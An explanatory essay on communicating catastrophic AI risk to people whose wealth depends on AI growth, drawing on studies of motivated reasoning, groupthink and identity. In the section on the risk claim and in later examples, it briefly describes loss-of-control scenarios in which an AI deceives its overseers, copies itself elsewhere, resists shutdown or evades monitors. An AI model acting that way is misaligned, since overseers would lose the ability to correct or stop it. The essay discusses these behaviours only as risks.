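# Communicating catastrophic AI risk to people whose livelihoods depend on AI growth

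## Who depends on AI growth, and what they are being told

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some of the people who most need to hear about it earn their living from AI. An engineer who accepts that her work might contribute to a catastrophe may have to give up her salary or think less of a career she is proud of. If she rejects the claim, neither she nor the person who made it can easily tell whether the evidence was too weak or she had too much to lose by agreeing.

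Listeners in her position are part of an *invested audience*, people whose income, wealth or career depends on an activity that someone calls dangerous. She is also one of the *AI builders*, meaning the researchers, engineers, managers and executives at companies that develop AI. The invested audience for this message also includes people who aren't builders and have other things to lose.

### The groups and their stakes

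Suppose AI growth slowed, because governments limited it or because the companies agreed to hold back. The losses would fall roughly like this.

| Group | What ties them to AI growth | What a slowdown would cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff with shares | Salary, plus shares and options that they can sell only in stages | Much of their paper wealth, and later perhaps the job |
| Founders and executives | Very large shareholdings and control of the company | Wealth, and the position from which they hoped to steer the technology |
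| Investors | Shares at a price that assumes years of growth | Capital, though holders of listed shares can sell |
| Chip and data-centre suppliers | Long-term orders, and the plant and debt they took on to fill them | Lost orders, with the loans still to repay |
| Contractors | Fees by the task or project, seldom any shares | Income, almost at once |
| Academics with industry funding | Grants, free computing time, jobs for their students | Research money, and perhaps a future job offer |

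The stakes can differ enormously within a single row, as they do among investors. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's venture firm, put $435 million into Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, valued that stake at around $7 billion. The firm could lose nine-tenths of that value and still have more than it invested. Someone who bought a share on the stock exchange at the opening price of $111.50 had lost a third of their money within about a week.

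Suppliers to AI companies depend on promises of future spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) used the company's pre-flotation filing to put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A pause in AI development would mean lost orders for these suppliers. Their shares already tend to move with their customers'. On 24 November 2026, CoreWeave and Nebius, which both rent out data-centre capacity, fell 8% while Anthropic fell 9%, according to Moadel (2026) in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*. One day's trading cannot show whether the suppliers fell because they depend on Anthropic or because investors were selling AI shares generally, but their shareholders lost money either way. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, which Mills (2026),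 in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, contrasted with the much smaller rewards for slowing down.

Academics and independent evaluators are often outsiders to the industry. But Mills also found distrust of independent safety groups, partly because some evaluators have close ties to the industry and partly because the AI research community shares a pool of investors and funders. A professor whose laboratory relies on donated computing time has a stake in the industry even without owning shares. Contractors perhaps have the least money at risk and the least protection, since few of them have shares to fall back on when the fees stop.

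### What AI staff own

Anthropic had to disclose what its staff held when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The flotation was the largest ever. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion before fees.

According to the filing, Anthropic employees held around 1.8 billion options (rights to buy a share at a fixed price, here $2.91 on average) and more than 1.1 billion shares' worth of other awards. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, valued the total at $232 billion at the offer price. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the average is roughly $44 million per employee.

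The $44 million is a mean, and early employees' holdings raise it considerably. According to the Hill.com compensation estimates that Cameron cited, nearly every employee is worth at least $1 million, up to 2,800 are worth more than $10 million, and 600 are worth more than $100 million. If those estimates are about right, the typical employee holds about $10 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, found the company advertising senior software engineering jobs at base pay of $320,000 to $405,000, so a $10 million holding equals about 25 years of base pay at the top of that range. The money also goes to people who don't train models. Of the roughly 500 jobs then open, about 90 were in sales and just over 60 were in AI research and engineering.

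Most of this wealth still depends on the share price. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35% becomes eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 earnings. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, fell as low as $73.85 the following week, and recovered to $106.45 on 30 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives a close of $119.68 by 3 December. Based on the share counts in the filing, the mean holding rose from about $39 million at the low to about $64 million in under two weeks. An employee who hears a proposal to pause AI development can use the share price to estimate how much money she might lose.

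Published figures for Anthropic's total value differ. Using the same first-day closing price, ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gave roughly $1.75 trillion and Cameron gave $1.27 trillion. The first figure is almost certainly larger because it includes shares that staff and others have a right to but do not yet hold. At $119.68 a share, the two methods give about $2.2 trillion and $1.6 trillion.

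Anthropic's seven founders hold about $19.9 billion each. *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that they filed to sell a combined $1.96 billion of shares in the week after the listing. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge reduces their personal gain from a higher share price, but they may want one just as much because the causes they plan to fund would benefit.

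Anthropic's leaders have worried about how this much money affects recruitment. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, described a "culture interview" that every candidate goes through. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Interviewers do not follow a fixed script, and other applicants remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that could hurt revenue. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had said they would not be happy, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer." The question may keep out some people who care only about the money. Candidates may also just learn what to say, since they lose nothing by giving the approved answer.

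### The claim about risk

People who warn of catastrophe from AI usually have three things in mind, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes fairly and in plain language. The first is misuse, in which someone uses a powerful model to design a biological weapon or cripple a country's infrastructure. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system deceives its overseers, copies itself elsewhere and resists shutdown. The third is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and the fear is that this happens faster than humans can understand or contain it. Recursive self-improvement is dangerous mainly because it could lead to misuse or loss of control before anyone has checked the system.

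Anthropic told investors in its filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also acknowledged that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a sentence in a prospectus is weak evidence of what its signatories believe. Mowshowitz thought the filing downplayed the danger quite a lot.

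The size of the risk is in dispute. Researchers use *p(doom)* for a person's stated probability that AI leads to such a catastrophe, and Axios collected several. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Elon Musk has given a figure as high as 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly", a broader outcome than extinction, with no date attached. These estimates cover different outcomes and periods, and nobody has a record of past cases to calculate them from. People also disagree about whether the problem is manageable. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that people can work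 out how to scale the models safely through willpower, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told her that he does not believe anyone can. A communicator who presents one figure as settled will be wrong, and an audience of AI builders will probably notice.

### Four different outcomes

A speaker who wants to "get through" to people with a stake in AI growth may want any of four results. The listener may come to *believe* that the risk is real. She may *say so* to colleagues or in public. She may *support a policy*, such as a law limiting recursive self-improvement. Or she may *make a personal sacrifice*, such as refusing a project or leaving a well-paid job.

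Each of these can happen without the others. In any workplace where speaking up might harm a career, people commonly believe things they don't say. Little of the internal discussion at AI companies reaches the public, but Kokotajlo, who is still invited to talk to their staff, described it to Mills as continuous, with people asking, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?"

Many AI builders now say openly that the danger is real, but it is easy to find some who have not changed course. Anthropic acknowledged the danger in its stock market filing. Yet Mowshowitz reads the same filing as showing that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan, and that its leaders argue rivals will beat them if they do not achieve it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters stood outside the company's headquarters on the day of its listing and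 demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. The protesters wanted Anthropic's leaders to act on a risk they already acknowledged.

People and companies can also support a policy without being willing to act on it alone. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow its frontier work only if the whole industry does. This is not necessarily hypocritical, because a company that stops while its competitors carry on bears all the losses from stopping and may reduce the danger very little. Similarly, a researcher may want every laboratory to slow down and still expect her own resignation to achieve nothing beyond leaving her job open. Some people resign anyway, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in September 2026.

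The four outcomes also need not occur in order. An executive might back a licensing law she thinks is pointless in order to burden smaller rivals, and an employee might quit over a quarrel with a manager and mention safety afterwards. So when researchers find that a talk made an audience more concerned, they have learned something about what those people believe, or at least what they will write on a questionnaire, but not how they would vote on a pause or what they would give up to get one.

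### Some terms, and where the evidence comes from

*Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. For example, a man selling his house gets a surveyor's report of damp. He hires a second surveyor, then a third, and stops when one of them finds the walls dry. He has not lied to anybody, but he has checked the bad news more carefully than the good news.

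*Framing* is choosing which aspects of the same facts to put first and how to word them. A butcher can label the same mince "80% lean" or "20% fat".

The *messenger* is the person who delivers the message. A teenager who ignores his parents' warnings about speeding may listen to a cousin who has crashed a car. *Format* is the setting and form of the message, and it can matter even when the wording and messenger stay the same. A neighbour who objects to loud music is likely to get a different response by ringing the bell and talking than by pushing a note under the door.

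Most of the evidence on how people respond to warnings about an industry they depend on comes from outside AI, especially from work on climate change and industrial hazards. It applies imperfectly to AI. A coal miner typically has a wage and a town to lose, whereas an Anthropic engineer may have $10 million in shares and several other employers who would hire her. Her chief executive has also said publicly that the danger is serious, which few miners have heard from theirs. It is hard to predict whether that makes her easier to persuade or merely used to the idea. Researchers have begun to ask AI company staff what they think but have hardly studied suppliers and investors, so anyone preparing to talk to a chip manufacturer or a pension fund has to rely mostly on analogy.

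## How money at stake changes beliefs about risk

Someone who depends on a dangerous activity can benefit from believing that it is safe, even when it isn't. In a 1982 model by the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens, higher wages attract workers to a hazardous job, and the workers then find it uncomfortable to think that they chose to risk their lives. As FEE's *Cognitive Dissonance Explains Certain Economic Behaviors* summarises the argument, they come to believe that the job is not hazardous and so do not buy the safety equipment on offer. The belief gives them peace of mind, but going without the equipment leads to accidents.

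Suppose a machine operator has a 2% chance of an injury that would cost her $200,000, and a $1,500 guard would remove the risk. Her expected loss without the guard is $4,000, so she should buy it. But if she has persuaded herself that the chance is only 0.5%, she will estimate the loss at $1,000 and decide against the guard. She then saves $1,500 but keeps an expected loss of $4,000, so her false belief costs her an expected $2,500. The belief leaves her better off only if the relief from fear is worth more than that to her.

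This explanation works best when the operator feels the fear before she can get a guard. If she could buy one on her first day, she would remove both the danger and the fear for $1,500. If she has to work for years without one, she may come to believe the machine is safe, and then see no need for a guard when one is offered.

People can deceive themselves slightly about a risk without losing money. Suppose a safety guard is worth buying whenever the risk of an accident is above 0.75%. An operator can talk herself down from 2% to 1%, feel better, and still buy the guard. Her belief costs her money only if it changes what she does. Similarly, an AI engineer whose estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe drifts from 20% to 5% may lose nothing if she would do the same job at either number.

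It is less clear how much real workers deceive themselves. Employers have to pay people extra to do dangerous work, and Viscusi's *Job Safety* puts the total in the United States at about $245 billion a year in 2004 dollars, or 5% of all wages. This suggests that at least some workers notice the danger, but it doesn't rule out self-deception, because Akerlof and Dickens's workers also took the job for the higher wage and changed their minds afterwards. Better evidence against self-deception is that workers in more dangerous industries see their jobs as more dangerous. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984) cites this finding and shows that chemical workers revised their views when they read new hazard labels. Workers' beliefs evidently respond to the facts, but workers could still be too optimistic across the board. If everyone halved the true risk, roofers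 would still rate their work as more dangerous than clerks do.

### When denial spreads through a company

The machine operator suffers the consequences of her own mistake. In a company, her colleagues' mistakes may affect her more than her own do, and *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) analyzes that situation.

In his model, the members of a group work on a joint project and all receive the same news about it. When the news is bad, each member can accept it and stop putting in effort, or explain it away and carry on. Members enjoy looking forward to a good future and dread a bad one, so explaining the news away feels better until the results arrive. But it also means they put effort into a project that may not deserve it. A fraction α of each member's payoff depends on her own effort, and the rest, 1 − α, depends on the others' average effort.

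The most important factor is whether carrying on despite bad news helps or hurts the group. Bénabou writes θL for the value of carrying on in that case. If θL is positive, colleagues who ignore the news help everyone, like team-mates who keep running when they are two goals down. The situation is then less bad than the news alone suggests, which makes it easier to face, so denial by some people makes others less likely to deny the news.

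If θL is negative, every colleague who ignores the news makes the future worse for the others. A clear example is a bank that keeps buying toxic mortgages after the warning signs appear. An employee there who faces the truth must accept both that the strategy is bad and that her colleagues are making it worse, so she has more reason to look away. Bénabou calls this the Mutually Assured Delusion principle. It doesn't require peer pressure. Nobody is copying a better-informed colleague either, because everyone has seen the same news.

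Write q for the chance, before any news arrives, that the project is good, and θH for its value if it is. Provided people's taste for hope falls within a certain range, the group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial when

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The right-hand side is the harm that other people's denial does to each member. The left-hand side reflects the ordinary appeal of thinking the project is good, which would exist even if nobody depended on anybody else. For example, a project might have a 90% chance of being good, and be worth 10 if it is and −5 if it is not. If nine-tenths of each person's payoff depends on colleagues, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 4.5, so the same staff with the same facts could all be realists or all be deniers. If only a fifth depends on colleagues, the right side falls to 1 and the two outcomes are no longer both possible.

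Bénabou expects collective denial mainly where a new and complex technology usually pays off but could occasionally be disastrous, and where people have few ways out. Frontier AI fits the first condition well. It also fits the second, because although an AI engineer can change employers more easily than most people, doing so wouldn't let her escape a global catastrophe. Bénabou lists global warming among the problems that leave a single person with little power and a lot at stake. He also points out that people who have a way out don't necessarily use it. Enron's employees had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in the company's stock and could have sold at nearly any point, but most never did.

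Now suppose an engineer's resignation would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, and that avoiding the catastrophe is worth $20 million to her. Acting on an accurate belief is then worth $20 to her, compared with $2,500 for the machine operator, so a mistaken belief would leave her better off if the comfort it gave her were worth more than $20.

That calculation leaves out everyone else. If she values each of the other eight billion or so lives at even $1,000, the same one-in-a-million reduction is worth about $8 million, more than she would earn in many years. So it matters a great deal whether she cares about strangers and whether she thinks her own choice makes any difference. But caring more does not necessarily make her more realistic, because, as Bénabou notes, altruism ties people to the group's fate much as a financial stake does, which makes bad news more painful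 to accept.

In Bénabou's model, realism and denial tend to spread from managers to workers, because a worker can lose her job through her manager's bad decisions, while her own bad decisions hardly affect the manager. A realist in this model is someone who acts on bad news. Some chief executives of AI companies, Dario Amodei among them, talk openly about the danger, but a chief executive who does this and keeps building leaves his staff facing the same prospect as before. His candour may therefore do less to make them realists than the model seems to imply.

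Warnings are also more useful before people commit their money or careers, when they can still act on the information. Afterward, bad news may only spoil their hopes, which gives them a strong reason not to listen. In this respect, a job applicant is a better audience than an employee waiting for her shares to vest. In Bénabou's model, a more frightening message can also backfire, because worse news can push a group of realists into denial if their fates are closely tied. Bénabou supports these claims with case studies of companies and financial crises, but nobody had tested the mechanism inside a firm when he wrote, so the model is a good source of hypotheses about AI companies but weak evidence about any particular one.

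### Giving people a stake at random

Surveys that compare AI builders with everyone else can't show that money changes beliefs, because people who are already optimistic about AI are more likely to take jobs building it. Some researchers have avoided this problem by assigning financial stakes at random.

In 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues ran an experiment with a mock lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Autor (2006) describes it in detail in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Each pair of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess, and then tried to settle. Some learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and others only after guessing. Those who knew their side first interpreted the evidence in that side's favour. Schwardmann,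 Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, estimate that this widened the gap between the two sides' guesses by about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), a follow-up study, tested a way to reduce the bias. It gave the same case to 49 pairs of MBA students and asked them to predict the judge's award, which had been $30,560. In the control group, plaintiffs' predictions averaged $21,783 more than defendants'. The other pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own side's case. Their gap was only $4,676, and 4% of them failed to settle, compared with 35% of the control group. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. AI engineers would probably react the same way if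 a speaker told them their shares were clouding their judgment. Asking them for the weakest points in their own company's safety plan might work better.

These effects are probably smaller than they first appeared. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles before reading. But the effect was much smaller than the original, and their Bayesian analysis put most of the weight on no effect. They still counted the replication as a success, which seems generous. The exact numbers from 49 pairs of students are also too uncertain to rely on heavily.

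Schwardmann and colleagues looked for the same thing outside the laboratory, at four international debating competitions with 473 debaters from 58 countries. The organisers randomly assign teams to argue for or against a motion and give them 15 minutes to prepare. One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. Just before the speeches, the researchers asked debaters for the probability that a relevant factual claim was true, and paid them for accuracy. One such claim was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area.

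Before the coin toss that decided their sides, the two groups of debaters believed the same things. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters were about 7 percentage points more likely than their opponents to believe a claim that helped their side. They had also become more confident that other teams arguing the same side would win. Both gaps remained after an hour of hearing the opposing case, though the gap in factual beliefs narrowed to about 5 points. Before the debate, their assigned side had no clear effect on how they divided a donation between charities. The effects were about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies. They are still notable because the debaters had no prior attachment to their position and knew they had got it by coin toss.

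The debaters were competing for status, and some of the shift in their beliefs may come from group identity. Other experiments used money more directly. In one by Chen and Gesche, cited by Schwardmann and colleagues, some participants earned a commission for recommending a particular investment and became 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. Imperfect Cognitions' *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes another, in which people who learned that they could earn money by persuading others of their ability became more confident in it themselves, even when they had to bet on being right. Bénabou cites a study by Mayraz that involved no persuasion. Mayraz assigned people to buy or sell at a future price and paid them for predicting it accurately, but their predictions still varied with what they stood to gain.

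People can also change their beliefs because they learn something from having money at stake. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2018) randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to a control group or to receive about $50 or $100 of Israeli or Palestinian financial assets. Recipients could trade the assets for up to seven weeks around the 2015 election. The researchers asked about politics in surveys that participants did not connect with the trading. Owning assets reduced the share voting for parties sceptical of peace talks by 4 to 5 percentage points, from 36% in the control group. It raised the share voting for parties that wanted to restart talks by 4 to 6 points, from 25%.

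Financial self-interest doesn't seem to explain the effect, which was at least as strong among participants whose holdings the researchers had cashed out before election day. Peace tends to raise share prices, but these participants no longer stood to gain from that. They followed the financial news more and came to expect a better economy under a peace agreement. Some effect on voting intentions lasted a year. Owning shares therefore doesn't necessarily make an AI employee more complacent. It may also lead her to follow the industry more closely, and what she learns could make her more worried.

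### When people see the risk and carry on anyway

Money can also change what people do without changing what they believe. Katja Grace's *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) describes a hypothetical person deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model yet. The decision-maker thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that threatens humanity. She values humanity's future a great deal, though less than ten times as much as her career, and calling off the project would hurt her career badly.

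Even if she values humanity's future at ten times her career, a 1% chance of losing that future counts for only a tenth of her career, so she deploys the model. She would have to value the future at a hundred times her career to justify giving her career up entirely. If she also thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival would deploy a similar model anyway, that figure rises to a thousand times. She reaches this decision without deceiving herself, because she gets the benefit and most of the harm from extinction would fall on other people.

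Better evidence might help persuade someone who has talked herself out of believing in the danger. It won't persuade someone who already puts the risk at 1%, correctly given the current evidence, and carries on anyway, unless it shows that the risk is higher. Both people behave the same way, so someone trying to persuade them can't tell them apart by their behavior.

One way to tell them apart is to watch what people do with their own money, where the incentives of the job no longer apply. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) studied the home purchases of managers who packaged American mortgages into securities before the 2008 crash. They took names from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006 and looked up the managers' homes in public records. They compared the managers with lawyers outside property law and stock analysts who did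 not cover housebuilders. The analysts were useful because they worked for similar firms and probably had similarly large bonuses to spend.

Managers who knew a crash was coming should have sold, or at least avoided buying more. Instead they bought second homes and moved into more expensive homes during the boom. Their housing investments did significantly worse than those of either comparison group. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they knew the market was unsound and sold it to others anyway. However, Cheng and colleagues could not see whether the managers had hedged in other ways, such as betting against housing shares, and the managers were not buying in the subprime market. The study also doesn't show whether a reasonable person could have spotted the bubble at the time.

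Bénabou cites work by Foote and colleagues on the analysts at these banks. The analysts understood fairly well how mortgage securities would perform if house prices fell, but they thought a fall was very unlikely. An AI engineer might similarly understand every step from a misaligned system to disaster, agree that each one is possible, and still give the whole chain a tiny probability. A speaker who only explains the mechanism may then be arguing for something the engineer already accepts.

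*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2016) compared the personal portfolios of 3,276 Canadian financial advisers with those of their clients. The advisers bought the same kind of expensive, actively managed funds as their clients and chased the same recent winners, although critics often say that advisers recommend expensive funds because they earn commission on them. Average fund expenses were 2.43% a year for advisers and 2.36% for clients, and both groups trailed their benchmarks by about 3% a year. The advisers would have earned more by copying their clients' portfolios exactly.

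The advisers also kept investing this way after leaving the industry, when they had no clients left to impress, so most of them evidently believed in what they sold. However, an earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves, so there was some ordinary self-interest too.

By contrast, commission seems to change the advice estate agents give, but not what they believe. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite work by Levitt and Syverson showing that agents leave their own homes on the market for longer than their clients' homes, and get higher prices. An agent who urges a client to accept a quick offer seems to know that waiting would bring a higher price, because she waits when she sells her own home.

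Paying people to be accurate is another way to test whether they believe what they report. If the debaters had only been reporting what suited their side, a bigger reward for the right answer should have narrowed the gap between the two sides. At two of the competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues randomly varied the prize between €5 and €50. The larger prize had no detectable effect on the gap in factual beliefs. It somewhat reduced the gap in confidence, but that reduction could easily be due to chance. Fifty euros is a small sum compared with the income from a career, but it was enough to make deliberate misreporting a poor choice.

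### How much is selection?

The studies of managers and advisers show that many insiders are sincere, but not that the money caused their beliefs. Someone who already thinks house prices will keep rising is more likely to go into mortgage finance, and someone who already believes in picking winning funds is more likely to become an adviser. The advisers who kept their habits after leaving might have acquired the belief on the job, or they might have arrived with it.

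The same difficulty arises with fossil-fuel workers. If oil engineers doubt climate change more than other engineers do, part of the reason may be that people who worry about the climate avoid the industry or leave it early. Comparing regions avoids some of this self-selection, because most people in a coal town didn't choose to be born there. But coal towns also differ from other places in their politics, education and sources of news, and the most worried residents may move away. A simple survey therefore can't separate the effect of the job from other differences between the people who have it and those who don't. A better study would follow the same people as they enter the industry and as they lose their jobs in it, and check whether their climate beliefs change with their income. Even if they do, beliefs might not be the main obstacle, since oil companies kept drilling even though their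 own scientists forecast global warming rather well.

In the debating experiment, a randomly assigned role shifted beliefs by about 7 percentage points in 15 minutes, although the participants were skilled arguers who knew the assignment was random. This is a rough estimate of a role's effect without selection, since people did not choose their roles to fit what they already believed. A career lasts much longer and pays much better, so its effect could be larger.

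AI builders' personal investments are mostly a poor test of what they believe about catastrophic risk. A mortgage manager who expected a crash could protect herself by selling her house. An AI engineer who expects human extinction gains nothing by selling her shares, since the cash would be worthless too, and if she does sell, she may only want to diversify. Comparing people's risk estimates before and after they leave is more informative. If former staff who have sold their shares give much higher estimates than they did while employed, the job was probably affecting their beliefs, or at least what they were willing to say. Ideally, someone would record the earlier estimates in confidence at the time, because people remember their past opinions badly.

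Some current staff, such as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, already give high estimates of the risk. That fits the idea that people can see a risk and carry on, but Hubinger is a safety researcher and may reasonably think his work reduces the risk. The machine operator could justify not buying the guard just by misjudging the risk of an accident. An engineer who already puts the risk from AI at 10% may stay in her job because she believes the world is safer with her company in the lead, and that may be the belief that money distorts. A speaker who spends the whole hour on the size of the risk will never address it.

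## How professional and group identity changes beliefs about risk

An AI engineer could have reasons to resist bad news about her work even if her shares were worthless. Many of her friends may be colleagues, and she may have spent ten years developing skills they admire. If she decides the work is dangerous, she risks losing some of their respect and some of her self-respect.

*Identity-protective cognition* is motivated reasoning that protects a person's standing in a group or her attachment to it. It begins when people treat her opinion of a factual claim as a sign of whose side she is on. Agreeing with the other side then hurts her standing with her own. So she scrutinizes evidence for the other side's claim more closely than evidence for her own, and she may not notice that she is doing it.

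Very few factual beliefs become signs of group membership. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues point out in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* that Americans do not divide into opposing groups over whether antibiotics work on bacterial infections. When a belief does become a sign of membership, an ordinary person usually has more to lose by disagreeing with her friends than by being wrong. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who tells his co-workers that he is worried about climate change. They might shun him, while his opinion makes no difference to the climate. An English professor in Boston who called the scientific consensus a hoax could expect similar treatment.

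The 2012 paper reports a survey of 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10 and took a test of basic science and arithmetic. People with higher scores worried very slightly less, the opposite of what we would expect if people dismissed climate change because they didn't understand the science. Values mattered far more than scores. People who favoured social hierarchy and disliked collective interference rated the risk 3.15 on average, while people with the opposite values rated it 7.4. The gap was wider among people who scored well, because higher scores went with less concern in the first group and more in the second.

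Those trends within the groups were weak. The stronger correlation was −0.12, so test scores accounted for less than 2% of the variation in concern. A survey like this also can't show why the gap widens. People who know more science may simply have read more of what their own side writes about it. Kahan and colleagues offered identity protection as a provisional explanation and said it needed experimental tests.

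### Does skill with numbers make the bias worse?

The "motivated numeracy" experiment was one such test. Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what it had found. For some participants, the study was about a skin cream. For others, it was about banning people from carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives the figures for one gun-control version:

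| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and in 84% of the cities without one, so the cities with a ban did better. Someone who looked only at the largest number, 223, could wrongly conclude that the ban increased crime. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer. Across all versions, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer.

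When the table was about skin cream, more numerate participants did better, and their politics made no meaningful difference. When it was about guns, highly numerate participants were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer if it suited their politics than if it didn't. For less numerate participants, the difference was 25 points. The suggested explanation is that numerate people accept the tempting wrong answer when they like it, and do the division only when they don't. That would make AI engineers, who are highly numerate, harder to persuade, but the 20-point gap between the two groups is imprecise, with a margin of error of 16 points.

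The result has not replicated well, although one team found it again in Australia. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) gave 746 western Europeans an immigration version of the experiment and found political bias, but the bias was no stronger among more numerate people. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* describes a pandemic version in which 1,114 people showed no political bias.

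Later papers disagree about how to interpret the results of *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021). *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* counts it among the studies that did not find the effect, while *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) calls its results mixed. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the narrower finding that people read the table less accurately when the topic is political.

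Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters had blamed failed replications on small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues checked with one of the original authors that their source of participants would be representative enough. They gave 2,355 Americans the same numbers, presented as data on one of five topics that included gun control, health care and taxation. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics, but skill with numbers improved accuracy by the same amount whether it did or not. On gun control, the original pattern reversed. Politics shifted accuracy by 19 points in the less numerate half and by 2 points in the more numerate half, though that difference could be due to chance.

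The bias is real but modest, and skill with numbers doesn't seem to make it worse or make people immune to it. The bias was still about 8 points after Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for people's existing beliefs about the topic. Neither speakers nor engineers should assume that engineers' skill makes them especially prone to fooling themselves, or that their training protects them.

Gustafsson and colleagues tested ways to reduce the bias, using a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for extremism. Explaining how to calculate the percentages helped only slightly, but printing them in the table helped a lot. A speaker with data on how often an AI system evades its monitors should probably show the rates side by side, even to people who could easily work them out.

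### When people trust different sources

People can disagree about the same evidence without being biased. In a 2019 review of research on climate opinion, James Druckman and Mary McGrath concluded that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning fits equally well with another explanation, that people want to be accurate but differ about which sources are credible.

Suppose two engineers each think there is a 10% chance that a new model would resist shutdown. An outside safety group then reports that it would. The first engineer thinks the group would report this 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise to 31%. The second thinks the group usually finds something alarming whatever it tests, and would report this 80% of the time if it were true and 70% if it were false. Her estimate should rise only to 11%. Both estimates follow correctly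 from what each engineer believes about the group, though at least one of them is wrong about it.

*Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather* (Bayes, Druckman and Molden, 2026) puts more weight on motivated reasoning, but much of the evidence it cites could also be explained by which sources people trust. In one study, 72% of strong Republicans knew that scientists think humans are causing climate change, but only 36% thought so themselves. Those who disagreed with the scientists may have been protecting their identity, or they may not have trusted climate scientists. In another study, participants rated an argument about oil drilling as stronger when it was attributed to their own party. They may have been showing party loyalty, or they may have considered their party a more reliable source.

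The same review reports that when a hurricane approached Florida in 2017, residents of Republican-leaning precincts were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to follow the advice to evacuate than residents of Democratic-leaning ones. This gap had not existed in earlier hurricanes. People who stay in the path of a hurricane are risking their lives, so this looks more like real distrust of the advice than a show of loyalty, though they may have come to distrust it because their party did.

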